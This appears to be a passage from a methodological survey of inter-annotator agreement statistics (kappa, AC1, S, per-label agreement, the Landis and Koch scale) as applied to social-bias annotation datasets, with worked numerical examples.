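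The other paradox is that Cohen's kappa can be higher when annotators use the labels at different rates than when they use them at similar rates. Suppose two people both call 45 of 100 sentences biased, both call 25 neutral and disagree on 30. If each person calls 15 of those 30 biased, each has used "biased" 60 times and Cohen's kappa is 0.375. If one person calls all 30 biased, the two have used it 75 and 45 times and Cohen's kappa is 0.429, although they still agree on 70 sentences. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves the general result for a fixed level of agreement. Fleiss' kappa is 0.375 in both cases because it pools the two people's labels.

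Defenders of kappa reply that a low value on skewed data is correct. Xie quotes Kraemer, Periyakoil and Noda, who say a kappa of zero means either that raters cannot detect the differences between patients or that there are hardly any to detect, and that this is "not a flaw in kappa". De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, explain the idea with weighing scales. An error of half a kilogram matters little for adults, who range from about 50 kg to over 100 kg, but the same scales are useless for telling newborn babies apart. Kappa likewise compares the size of the errors with how much the things measured vary.

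Xie finds this unconvincing, because professionally qualified raters who agree on 70%, 80% or 90% of cases should get some credit. But such agreement is weak evidence when one label is very common. In Gwet's example, one rater said two people lacked the trait and the other said five did, with no overlap. If the purpose was to find the people without the trait, a kappa near zero describes the result fairly.

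If the reply is right that a kappa of zero can mean either poor annotators or uniform items, then kappa alone isn't enough to judge annotators. The annotators in the derived example were right 90% of the time at every prevalence. Their low kappa at 5% prevalence is a good reason to be cautious about any individual "biased" label, but it doesn't justify dismissing the annotators.

### Five disagreements in 50 news articles

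*BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) reports both high agreement and low kappa in a dataset of 50 English news articles. Two trained annotators, one with a master's degree in psychology and the other studying for one in linguistics, recorded whether each article contained any of nine features that exploit readers' mental shortcuts. These features include stereotyping, on which their Cohen's kappa was 0.53, and the "bandwagon effect", in which a writer supports a claim by appealing to its popularity.

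One annotator found the bandwagon effect in three articles and the other in four, and they agreed on 45 of the 50. Chance agreement was 0.87, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.23. These figures imply that at least one annotator marked the effect in six articles, and both marked it in just one of those.

Fettach and De Bie attribute the bandwagon effect's low kappa to its rarity, but that can't be the whole explanation, because two other rare categories did much better. The final dataset, after a third person had reviewed the labels, had seven articles with the bandwagon effect and seven that used the story of a single identifiable victim, yet kappa for the victim category was 0.62. Declinism, the suggestion that things used to be better, appeared in six articles and had a kappa of 0.56. Rarity makes a low kappa more likely, but annotators can still avoid one if they recognise the same few cases.

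The difference between these categories may also be luck, since a kappa for a rare label is very imprecise. If one annotator had marked one more of the articles that the other had marked, kappa for the bandwagon effect would have been 0.46. If one of them had missed the article they shared, it would have been −0.06. Bland's approximate standard error is

SE = √[P̄(1 − P̄) / N] / (1 − Pₑ)

which is 0.33 here and gives a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.87. The approximation is rough with only five disagreements, but no method could extract much precision from so few marked articles.

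Even with 100 items, kappa can be unstable when one label is rare. Erdmann and colleagues cite a case with 100 items and two raters in which changing one label reduces kappa from 1.0 to 0.66. This happens if only two of the items are positive. In their simulations with 100 items, two raters and a prevalence below 10%, the 95% intervals for kappa were nearly always more than 0.35 wide. Finding more items with the rare label helps much more than adding neutral items.

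### When annotators draw the line in different places

Annotators can also differ in how much evidence of bias they require. Two annotators might rank a set of comments in the same order, from harmless to plainly demeaning, but still disagree on 40% of them because one labels the most demeaning half as biased and the other only the most demeaning tenth.

BAIT includes a case where two annotators differed almost entirely in how readily they applied a label. One found negativity bias, an emphasis on bad news over good, in 24 of the 50 articles, and the other found it in 11. Kappa was 0.47. These numbers imply that they agreed on 37 articles and that the stricter annotator's 11 were all among the other's 24. With rates this different, they could not have agreed on more than 37 articles, so 0.47 was the highest Cohen's kappa they could have reached. Fettach and De Bie also describe this as a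 difference in threshold rather than scattered judgements.

A larger example comes from *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Psychology professors and doctoral students who specialise in stigma judged whether news passages and Reddit posts about six conditions, such as depression and schizophrenia, expressed stigma. In the second round of labelling, three annotators gave the same answer on 62% of 120 texts. In the third round, a doctoral student replaced one of the professors, and unanimous agreement fell to 39% of 150 texts. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of these texts, while the two who had stayed found it in 30.0% and 24.7%.

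The published label shares and agreement rates are enough to reconstruct how each pair voted on the 150 texts and then calculate both kappas.

| Pair | Both chose "stigma" | Only the first did | Only the second did | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning annotators, 30.0% and 24.7% | 18 | 27 | 19 | 69.3% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Returning (30.0%) and new | 38 | 7 | 62 | 54.0% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
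| Returning (24.7%) and new | 35 | 2 | 65 | 55.3% | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The disagreements with the new annotator were almost all in one direction. The new annotator flagged 35 of the 37 texts that the strictest annotator found stigmatising, plus 65 others. The two returning annotators disagreed less often, but in both directions, with 27 texts flagged only by one and 19 only by the other. Baes and colleagues conclude that the new annotator drove the fall in agreement, and Fleiss' kappa supports that conclusion. But on Cohen's kappa, which largely discounts differences in label rates, the new annotator agreed with the strictest one about as well as the other returning annotator did. This suggests that the two returning annotators were not especially good at picking out the same texts.

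Even when Fleiss' kappa is the right choice because other people should be able to reproduce the labels, the direction of the disagreements helps in deciding what to do next. Disagreements that run in one direction point to a missing rule about where to draw the line, while disagreements in both directions suggest that annotators are looking for different things. Baes and colleagues resolved disputed texts through discussion and analysed the disagreements to sharpen the guidelines, especially on how to separate texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it. In one difficult post, a teenager described how their mother dismissed their ADHD as an excuse. The teenager was reporting stigma without stigmatising anyone, but the team eventually labelled the post as stigmatising.

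### Bennett's S and Gwet's AC1

Statisticians who dislike kappa's dependence on prevalence have proposed other chance terms. The simplest is in a coefficient called S, which Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein published in 1954. It sets chance agreement at 1/k for k categories, as if annotators who had not read the items would choose every label equally often:

S = (P̄ − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

With two labels, S is 2P̄ − 1. It is also called the G-index or PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). Erdmann and colleagues recommend it as one option for very uneven categories because its zero point has a clear meaning, which is the lowest agreement a labelling procedure can produce with that many categories.

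Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement from the label shares, but in the opposite way to kappa. For two labels,

AC1 = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = 2p(1 − p)

The table shows both coefficients for the annotators who are right 90% of the time. The last row is for a collection with no biased sentences.

| Prevalence of bias | Fleiss' kappa | S | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
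| 10% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

S stays constant because, with two labels, it is only raw agreement on a different scale, so it has the same weaknesses. For instance, two annotators who each call a random 5% of sentences biased get an S of 0.81. A project could also raise S by adding a category that nobody uses. An agreement of 0.82 gives an S of 0.64 with two labels, and adding an unused third label raises it to 0.73. Xie reports Krippendorff's objection that S cannot indicate the reliability of a set of data, because its correction does not depend on how common each category is.

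Gwet's argument for AC1 starts by supposing that an annotator knows the answer for some items and flips a fair coin for the others. Someone who knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will be right 90% of the time, like the annotators in the example. Two such people both know the answer for 64% of items. On the other 36%, at least one is guessing, and they match by luck half the time, or on 18% of all items. If we remove those lucky matches, the two agree on 64 of every 82 remaining items, or 78%. Gwet thinks a coefficient should estimate this quantity, which is the same at every prevalence.

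Gwet infers how much guessing occurred from the label shares, since it can't be observed directly. Coin flips would push the labels towards an even split, so he treats a lopsided split as a sign of little guessing. He approximates the probability that someone guessed by 4p(1 − p) and multiplies it by one half, the chance that a guess produces a match. At 5% prevalence, AC1 is 0.76, close to the target of 0.78, while kappa is 0.25. When half the sentences are biased, all three coefficients miss the target, at 0.64. Xie adds that AC1's chance term can never exceed 0.5, which keeps AC1 from varying as wildly as kappa.

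AC1's weak point is its assumption that an annotator who guesses is equally likely to pick either label. When most comments are neutral, a bored annotator is more likely to keep clicking "not biased" than to choose at random. This makes the label shares more unequal, which lowers AC1's correction for chance. Two annotators who each label a random 5% of sentences as biased, without reading any, have an expected AC1 of 0.90 and an expected kappa of zero.

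Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, extend this objection. They point out that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent labels differ, so AC1 compares observed agreement with an expected disagreement. For the same raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more skewed, which is when high agreement is easiest to reach. In their example, two raters each label 90% of cases positive and agree on 80%, the least agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. They also consider Gwet's claim that AC1 has less statistical bias circular, because he measures each coefficient against a true value that he defined within the model behind AC1.

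AC1 has nevertheless become popular. Vach and Gerke attribute this partly to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which compared the two coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients and had Gwet as a co-author. But the two scales are not interchangeable, and both Vach and Gerke and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warn against applying Landis and Koch's labels for kappa to AC1.

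The choice of coefficient can change how reliable a dataset's labels appear. Baes and colleagues reported AC1, which was 0.49 for the two returning annotators and 0.08 and 0.11 for their pairings with the new one. Fleiss' kappa for the returning pair is only 0.23, because much of their agreement was about the many texts without stigma. BanglaBBQ, a set of bias questions in Bengali, has a much wider gap, with a kappa of 0.021 and an AC1 of 0.798. AC1 reasonably estimates how often annotators knew the answer, if we accept Gwet's model of guessing. But it doesn't show that they can tell biased text from neutral text, since it would be 0.78 in the example even if there were no biased text. Datasets of social-bias text usually exist to make that distinction, so AC1 without kappa is weak evidence that their labels are reliable.

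### Agreement on each label separately

de Vet and colleagues prefer to abandon the single number and report agreement on positive and negative labels separately. Agreement on "biased" is twice the number of items that both annotators called biased, divided by the total number of "biased" labels they gave. It answers a practical question: if one annotator calls a sentence biased, how likely is the other to do the same? Agreement on "not biased" works the same way. With n annotators and s votes for "biased" on an item, the general form is

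Agreement on "biased" = Σ s(s − 1) / [(n − 1) Σ s]

where both sums run over all items.

For the annotators with 90% accuracy, agreement on "biased" and agreement on "not biased" are both 82% when half the sentences are biased. At 5% prevalence, agreement on "not biased" is 90% but agreement on "biased" is only 36%. For the bandwagon effect in BAIT, agreement is 95% on its absence and 29% on its presence. These two figures describe the annotators' agreement better than either the 90% raw agreement or the kappa of 0.23. The same two figures are worth reporting for rare labels in other datasets, including the Social Bias Frames label for posts whose writer seems to belong to the group they are discussing.

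Fleiss' kappa is the agreement on either label, corrected for chance. Subtracting the pooled share of "biased" labels, 14%, from the 36% agreement on "biased" and dividing by the largest possible gain, 86%, gives 0.25, the same as kappa. The same calculation for "not biased" also gives 0.25. A user of the dataset would experience the uncorrected agreement.

de Vet and colleagues illustrate the difference with invented figures that mimic a real study of arthritis. Two rheumatologists looked for worsening joint damage in pairs of X-rays from 46 patients, and agreed on 83% of them whether or not they knew which X-ray came first. When they knew the order, they reported damage in about 80% of patients, and kappa was 0.45. When they did not, they reported it in 37%, and kappa was 0.63. Agreement on "no worsening" was 56% in the first case and 86% in the second, so knowing the order made that particular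 answer much less dependable. The patients were the same, which is a reminder that label shares reflect the annotators' thresholds as well as the true prevalence.

Separate agreement does not correct for chance, so it should be read alongside how often each annotator used each label. In the stigma study, the two returning annotators agreed on 44% of their "stigma" labels, while each agreed with the new annotator on slightly more than half. The higher figure does not show that the new annotator is a better match, because someone who flags two thirds of all texts will flag many of the same texts as anyone else by chance.

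### What to report together

Any report should include raw agreement, preferably with the counts, because "45 of 50" is easier to judge than "90%". It should also give each annotator's label shares, because an average would hide the difference between 66.7% and 24.7%. With two annotators and two labels, these figures are enough to reconstruct the full table of votes and calculate every coefficient in this section. With more than two annotators, the number of items with each split of votes is enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa, S and AC1.

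Authors should name the coefficient exactly and, if they chose AC1 or S because one label is rare, report kappa as well. They should describe how they selected the items, so that readers do not apply a kappa from an enriched sample to ordinary text. They should also give a confidence interval for the coefficient, from the bootstrap or from Gwet's variance formula for Fleiss' kappa. For the bandwagon effect, a full report would give agreement on 45 of 50 articles, positive-label shares of 6% and 8%, agreement of 29% on the positive label, and a Cohen's kappa of 0.23 with a rough interval from −0.40 to 0.87.

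## What the Landis and Koch scale establishes

The kappa of 0.23 for the bandwagon effect in BAIT is "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale, which most papers use, but its confidence interval overlaps all six grades, from "poor" to "almost perfect". The word "fair" doesn't show this uncertainty. It also sounds like a judgement of the labels, although the paper that introduced the scale gave no grounds for one.

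### Two neurologists and 218 patients

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, set out a general statistical method for studying agreement between observers who sort cases into categories. It can test whether two observers use the categories at different rates, or whether they agree more about one group of patients than another. The worked example came from a 1953 study of multiple sclerosis in which two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, read the records of 149 Winnipeg patients and 69 New Orleans patients. Each neurologist classified every patient as certain, probable, possible, or doubtful to definitely not. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients.

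To keep their wording consistent, Landis and Koch attached a label to each range of kappa:

| Label | Range of kappa |
|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 0.81–1.00 |
| Substantial | 0.61–0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.41–0.60 |
| Fair | 0.21–0.40 |
| Slight | 0.00–0.20 |
| Poor | below 0.00 |

Landis and Koch justify their scale in only one sentence, where they concede that the divisions are "clearly arbitrary" but call them useful "for the discussion of the specific example", meaning the neurologists' diagnoses. They cite no data to support the cut-offs and don't say how labels in each band can safely be used.

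They then calculated kappa under four definitions of agreement, each more tolerant than the one before.

| Disagreements treated as agreement | Winnipeg patients | New Orleans patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.208 | 0.297 |
| Certain with probable | 0.328 | 0.332 |
| Also possible with doubtful | 0.408 | 0.386 |
| Any two neighbouring classes | 0.596 | 0.789 |

The diagnoses are the same in every row, yet the New Orleans kappa rises from "fair" to "substantial". Landis and Koch apply their labels to the results only once, to say that reliability reaches "moderate" to "substantial" only under the most tolerant definition. They conclude overall that the two neurologists did not use the diagnostic criteria in a very distinct way, so "fair" agreement was a sign of trouble in the paper that introduced the scale.

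Measuring agreement on the severity of bias involves the same choice of how much credit to give a near miss. Artstein and Poesio recommend coefficients that give such credit for many labelling tasks, but warn that these coefficients are even harder to interpret.

Two of the eight kappas, 0.208 and 0.408, fall into gaps between the scale's printed ranges. Rounding to two decimals puts each in the higher band. AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a book chapter by Gwet, closes the gaps by starting each band where the previous one ends.

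### One kappa, several verdicts

Other statisticians divided the range of kappa differently. In a 1981 textbook, Fleiss called values below 0.40 poor, those from 0.40 to 0.75 intermediate to good, and higher ones excellent. Altman's 1991 version keeps most of the Landis and Koch cut-offs but merges the two lowest bands into "poor" and renames the top two "good" and "very good". *Benchmarking Kappa for Software Process Assessment Reliability Studies* (El Emam, 1998) reports that Altman also wrote that any kappa much below 0.5 would indicate poor agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a scale on which 0.41 is "moderate".

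In a 2012 article for medical researchers, McHugh proposed a stricter scale than Landis and Koch's. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* lists its bands as no agreement up to 0.20, minimal from 0.21, weak from 0.40, moderate from 0.60, strong from 0.80 and almost perfect above 0.90. Under Krippendorff's convention for alpha, researchers can rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80 and draw tentative conclusions from 0.667 upwards. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, from the manual for ATLAS.ti, a program for analysing texts and interviews, gives the sample size two coders need for minimum alphas of 0.667, 0.80 and 0.90. Landis and Koch give no sample sizes for their bands.

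| Scale | Verdict on 0.45 | Verdict on 0.65 | Verdict on 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | moderate | substantial | substantial |
| Fleiss | intermediate to good | intermediate to good | excellent |
| Altman | moderate | good | good |
| McHugh | weak | moderate | moderate |
| Krippendorff (for alpha) | too low | too low | tentative conclusions only |

A score of 0.65 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's convention. The label "moderate" is also ambiguous, since it covers 0.41 to 0.60 on the Landis and Koch scale and 0.60 to 0.79 on another. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study that used Fleiss' kappa, therefore interprets its results on both scales and lists the ranges of each.

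With two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.61 corresponds to raw agreement of about 80%, and two equally accurate annotators who make independent mistakes reach it when each is right about 89% of the time. McHugh argues for a stricter scale because 61% agreement would mean almost 40% of the data was faulty, which would be unacceptable in a clinical laboratory. McHugh accepts that kappa runs lower than raw agreement, but still equates a reliability of 0.50 to 0.60 with 40% to 50% erroneous data. Medicine may well need a stricter scale, because a wrong label can harm a patient, but McHugh's arithmetic doesn't establish what its cutoffs should be.

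McHugh also credits Landis and Koch's 1977 ranges to Cohen, and *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* repeats the mistake. Anyone who looks for the ranges in Cohen's work will miss Landis and Koch's admission that they are arbitrary.

El Emam describes two possible bases for such a scale. A norm-referenced scale compares a kappa with those that similar studies have achieved, and a criterion-referenced scale compares it with the level that some decision requires. The Landis and Koch bands have neither basis. El Emam judged that nobody knew enough about the consequences of unreliable ratings to build a criterion-referenced scale for his own field, the assessment of how software companies work, so he built a norm-referenced one. He took 70 kappas from assessments of 19 projects in seven European organisations and divided them at the quartiles (0.44, 0.62 and 0.78). He labelled the bottom quarter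 "poor" and the top quarter "excellent".

Someone could do the same for social-bias text, preferably using only datasets with the same number of labels and a similar share of biased items. This would at least show whether a kappa of 0.45 is unusual. But a quarter of the kappas in the reference set will always be rated "poor" on such a scale, even if they are all good, and the highest will be rated "excellent" even if the whole field labels badly.

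### Equally accurate annotators in different bands

Annotators with "substantial" agreement may be no more accurate than annotators with "moderate" agreement, because kappa also depends on the number of categories. In *Detecting Sequential Patterns and Determining Their Reliability With Fallible Observers*, Bakeman and colleagues (1997) calculated the kappas that equally fallible observers would get on different tasks. When observers are 85% accurate and all categories are equally common, kappa is 0.49 with two categories, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten.

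A short calculation gives the same figures. Let a be the accuracy and k the number of categories, and suppose that a mistaken annotator is equally likely to choose any of the wrong labels. Two annotators agree when both are right, with probability a², or when both make the same mistake, with probability (1 − a)²/(k − 1). Chance agreement is 1/k. Putting these into the formula for kappa and simplifying gives

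κ = [(ka − 1) / (k − 1)]²

For two categories and 85% accuracy, kappa is 0.7², or 0.49. Solving the formula for a gives the accuracy annotators need for a kappa of 0.61, where the "substantial" range begins.

| Categories | Raw agreement at 85% accuracy | Kappa at 85% accuracy | Band | Accuracy needed for 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.49 | moderate | 89.1% |
| 3 | 0.734 | 0.60 | moderate | 85.4% |
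| 5 | 0.728 | 0.66 | substantial | 82.5% |
| 10 | 0.725 | 0.69 | substantial | 80.3% |

Raw agreement falls slightly down the table while kappa rises. This is reasonable, because annotators are less likely to match by chance with ten options than with two. But it means that a band can't be used to grade annotators. Even the top band, "almost perfect", allows more error than its name suggests. When two labels are equally common, annotators can reach it while each mislabelling up to one sentence in twenty.

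Bakeman and colleagues found that kappa is lower when categories are few and unequally common, and concluded that no single value is acceptable in all cases. Labelling text as "biased" or "not biased" usually meets both conditions. For the annotators in the previous section who were right 90% of the time, kappa dropped from "substantial" to "fair" when the share of biased sentences fell from 50% to 5%. A project that asks which of ten social groups a sentence targets can reach "substantial" more easily if its annotators are equally accurate, but they may not be, because more categories often require finer distinctions.

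### Intervals wider than a band

The bands are only about 0.20 wide, and many confidence intervals are wider. The variances Landis and Koch printed for their own estimates give the strict New Orleans kappa of 0.297 a 95% interval of 0.14 to 0.45, which overlaps the "slight", "fair" and "moderate" bands. McHugh's worked example, a kappa of 0.85 from 222 observations, has an interval of 0.78 to 0.92, which overlaps two Landis and Koch bands and three of McHugh's own.

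Gwet objects that the usual practice ignores precision. The AgreeStat chapter notes that a coefficient of 0.50 may be acceptable with 25 subjects, three raters and four categories, but is not statistically significant with ten subjects, two raters and two categories. With so few subjects, chance alone can produce a coefficient that high. Two people who label ten sentences by tossing coins will agree on at least eight of them about once in 18 attempts, and eight matches give a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60 if the labels are evenly split.

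AgreeStat's earlier edition of the chapter explains how to assign a band by probability. The method centres a bell curve on the estimated kappa, with a width that depends on the standard error, and finds the share of the curve in each band. Gwet then adds these shares from the top band down and chooses the first band at which the total exceeds 95%.

The ten sentences used earlier to explain Fleiss' kappa had a kappa of 0.44 and a standard error of 0.16. The table applies Gwet's rule to those sentences and to larger collections with the same mixture of votes, and therefore the same kappa.

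| Band | 10 sentences | 100 sentences | 1,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Substantial | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 44% | 80% | over 99% |
| Fair | 33% | 20% | under 1% |
| Slight | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Poor | under 1% | 0% | 0% |
| **Band under Gwet's rule** | slight | fair | moderate |

For ten sentences, the total for "moderate" and above is only 60%. Adding "fair" raises it to 93%, which is still too low, so the rule assigns the next label down, "slight". A project would need about 550 such sentences for the whole 95% interval to be above 0.40.

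Gwet's method improves on reading the band directly from the estimate, and its table of probabilities is informative. The final one-word label is less informative, because "slight" could describe annotators who barely agree or a study too small to show that they agree well, and those problems need different remedies. Gwet acknowledges that calling agreement poor means only that the data could not rule out poor agreement, and that the true agreement might still be excellent. Reporting kappa with its interval distinguishes the two problems and takes no more space.

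### From a description to a requirement

Masakhane's *Annotation Agreement*, a guide from a network of researchers who work on language technology for African languages, shows how the bands become a standard for judging datasets. It presents the six ranges as the usual way to interpret "Kappa-based" measures, followed immediately by a second list of what to conclude about the dataset. Below 0.40, the dataset's quality "should be carefully reviewed". Agreement from 0.40 to 0.60 is acceptable for difficult or subjective tasks, from 0.60 to 0.80 it is good, and above 0.80 it is very strong.

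Landis and Koch used 0.40 as the boundary between "fair" and "moderate" agreement. Masakhane's guide uses the same number to separate datasets that need a careful review from those that may not. A low score doesn't mean a dataset should be rejected, and Masakhane says lower scores may be acceptable for tasks such as labelling offensiveness, where people differ. Masakhane also asks projects to release each annotator's labels so that others can check more than the score.

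Even so, a cutoff of 0.40 can lead to the wrong project being sent back for review. Annotators who are 82% accurate will score above 0.40 if half the sentences are biased, while annotators who are 90% accurate will score well below it if only 5% are. A review might be worthwhile in the second case, because many of the "biased" labels would be wrong, but reviewers should not begin by assuming that the annotators did poor work.

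People who want a threshold also disagree on where to put it. *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine* reports a proposal to accept clinical tests with a kappa above 0.40. El Emam cites Hartmann, who in 1977 wanted kappas above 0.60, and McHugh considers anything below 0.60 inadequate. Krippendorff's thresholds are higher still.

A defensible threshold would have to depend on how the labels will be used. Scattered mistakes in training data partly cancel out as the dataset grows, so they often do little harm to a classifier. Systematic disagreement is more dangerous because the classifier can learn it as a pattern. For example, if one annotator labels every joke about women "not biased" and happens to label most of the jokes, the classifier may learn that jokes are harmless. Two datasets can have the same kappa even if one contains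 mostly scattered mistakes and the other mostly systematic disagreement. When labels are used to decide whether to remove someone's post, scattered mistakes are less acceptable too, because each one affects a person.

### Bands made for kappa, applied to AC1

Gwet notes that people often use these scales with coefficients other than kappa. With AC1, the results can be absurd. When 5% of sentences are biased, switching from kappa to AC1 raises the rating of the 90% accurate annotators' agreement from "fair" to "substantial". The same switch raises the rating for BanglaBBQ's labels from "slight" to "substantial". Under AC1, two annotators who each label a random 5% of sentences "biased" would be expected to reach "almost perfect" agreement.

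The study of neck examinations applies the bands to PABAK, also called S. With two labels, "substantial" on PABAK begins at raw agreement of about 80%, however common each label is. The study also equates a kappa of zero with 50% raw agreement. That is always true of PABAK with two labels, but of Fleiss' kappa only if both labels are equally common.

Gwet's solution is to calculate the band probabilities separately for each coefficient, using its own standard error. This accounts for differences in precision but doesn't make the scales equivalent, because an AC1 of 0.76 from a large dataset would have a very small standard error and fall firmly in the "substantial" band. James rightly warns that scores from different measures are not always comparable. A paper that reports AC1 should give the number without a Landis and Koch adjective.

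### The case for keeping the words

People who use the scale often know its weaknesses. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* calls the categories arbitrary but uses them because orthopaedic researchers recognise them. El Emam supposes that medicine accepted such scales because researchers found them useful over years of using kappa. Gwet also finds the Landis and Koch scale acceptable, and thinks the choice of scale matters less than how people use it. However, he criticises Fleiss's middle band for being too wide and for joining "intermediate" and "good", which mean different things.

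The scale's shared vocabulary has some value. Someone who has never calculated a kappa will learn more from "0.12, slight agreement" than from "0.12" alone, and is less likely to think it means that 12% of the labels are correct. Higher bands also correspond to higher kappas. If a team rewrites its guidelines, asks the same annotators to label comparable sentences, and sees kappa rise from 0.25 to 0.70, "from fair to substantial" accurately describes the improvement.

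This defence applies only when a paper reports the kappa alongside words such as "substantial agreement". It is weak for comparisons between datasets, where readers are most tempted to use the words.

### Comparing with a second round of labelling

Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, propose judging a kappa against a repetition of the same labelling instead of a fixed scale. They demonstrate the method on four million judgements of facial expressions from such a replication, which they also released. According to James's summary, they argue that fixed thresholds are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks.

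A second team labels the same items under the same guidelines, and the researchers calculate kappa within each team. They also calculate agreement between the teams with a measure based on Cohen's kappa. This measure compares each label from the first team with each label from the second on the same item, and corrects for how often each team uses each label. If the teams are interchangeable, agreement between them should be about as high as agreement within them.

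The ten sentences can illustrate what this adds. The first row of votes is the original one, and the second is invented.

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First team, votes for "biased" | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second team, votes for "biased" | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Each team has a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, so each has "moderate" agreement. But all five members of the first team call sentence 1 biased, and only one member of the second team does, so five of the 25 cross-team pairs match on that sentence. Over all ten sentences, 52% of cross-team pairs match, against 50% expected by chance, so kappa between the teams is 0.04. Each team is fairly consistent, but its labels are almost unrelated to the other team's, which a dataset builder with only the first team's votes could not have known.

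When a second team labels the same items with the same categories, the number of categories and the share of biased text no longer distort the comparison, so a replication is particularly useful when kappa is low. Suppose a dataset in which bias is rare has a kappa of 0.25. If a second, carefully trained team also gets about 0.25, both among its own members and against the first team, the low score probably comes from the task or the sample rather than the annotators. If the second team gets 0.60 among its own members, the first team's training deserves a closer look.

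Replication costs money, although a random sample of a few hundred items would often be enough. Two teams from the same crowd platform may also resemble each other more than either resembles the people the text describes. Replication is norm-referenced, like El Emam's quartiles, so a second team can show that a kappa of 0.25 is normal for a task, but not that labels of that quality are good enough to use.

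The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) treats cross-replication as a step towards measuring validity. This is plausible if the second team is more likely to be right, for example because its members are experts whose judgement has been checked in some other way. High agreement between two ordinary crowds is evidence only of reliability, since both could share the same stereotype.

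### Reading a band in a paper

A Landis and Koch band, printed next to the kappa and the name of the coefficient, supports a few modest statements:

- The estimated kappa lies in a known range, which readers can translate into any other scale.
- Agreement improved between two rounds of labelling, if the items and categories were comparable and the difference is larger than sampling error would explain.
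- The annotators agreed more than chance would predict, if the lower end of the interval is above zero.

It does not support these:

- The labels are correct, or accurate enough for a particular use.
- One dataset's annotators were better than another's, when the datasets differ in their number of labels or their share of biased text.
- The true kappa lies in the same band as the estimate, unless the whole interval does.
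- Different annotators would have labelled the same sentences "biased".
- An AC1, a PABAK or a weighted kappa in the same range reflects the same level of agreement.

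## What agreement scores for social-bias labels have shown

Published agreement scores for social-bias labels range from about 0 to 1, sometimes within one dataset. The differences usually come from who the annotators were, what they had to decide and how the researchers chose the text.

### Crowd workers, film experts and three New Zealanders

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early large dataset of 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and online hate communities. Three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the United States or Canada labelled each post. Workers who found a post potentially offensive also answered whether it targeted a group, which group, and whether the writer seemed to belong to it (in-group speech). Averaged over the questions, raw agreement was 82.4% and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45.

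| Question | Share of positive labels | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the post offensive? | 44.8% | 76% | 0.51 |
| Did the writer intend to offend? | 43.4% | 75% | 0.46 |
| Does it target a group? | 50.9% | 74% | 0.48 |
| Is it lewd? | 7.9% | 94% | 0.62 |
| Does the writer belong to the group? | 4.6% | 94% | 0.17 |

The average hides a large difference between the last two rows. Workers disagreed in 6% of comparisons on both questions, but judging by the alphas, chance alone would have produced disagreement in about 16% of comparisons on lewdness and only 7% on in-group speech. If we ignore the occasional "maybe", a second worker agreed about 65% of the time when one called a post lewd, but only about 20% of the time when one thought the writer belonged to the group. Sap and colleagues attribute the low alpha to the subtlety of the question and the rarity of the label. Rarity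 can't be the main reason, since lewd posts were also rare and had the highest alpha. For the in-group labels, 0.17 is a better guide to reliability than the average.

Singh, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Hollywood Identity Bias Dataset*, considered their task too complex for crowd workers. They chose two annotators with expertise in American history, culture and politics to label 49,117 sentences from 35 film scripts. The annotators saw each sentence with a description of the scene and the surrounding dialogue. Cohen's kappa was 0.71 on whether a sentence was biased, and averaged 0.64 over seven categories of bias, such as gender, religion and occupation.

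That average includes a perfect 1.00 for bias about LGBTQ people, and would be 0.58 without it. It also leaves out two labels on which the experts agreed much less. Kappa was 0.44 for stereotypes and 0.33 for "sensitivity", which roughly means that a sentence targets someone's identity in a way that could cause tension. Singh and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have lacked historical knowledge about some communities. The definitions probably also lowered agreement. For example, "White men can not dance" counts as a stereotype but "Some white men can not dance" counts as a fact, and a stereotype becomes a bias when someone turns it into an opinion.

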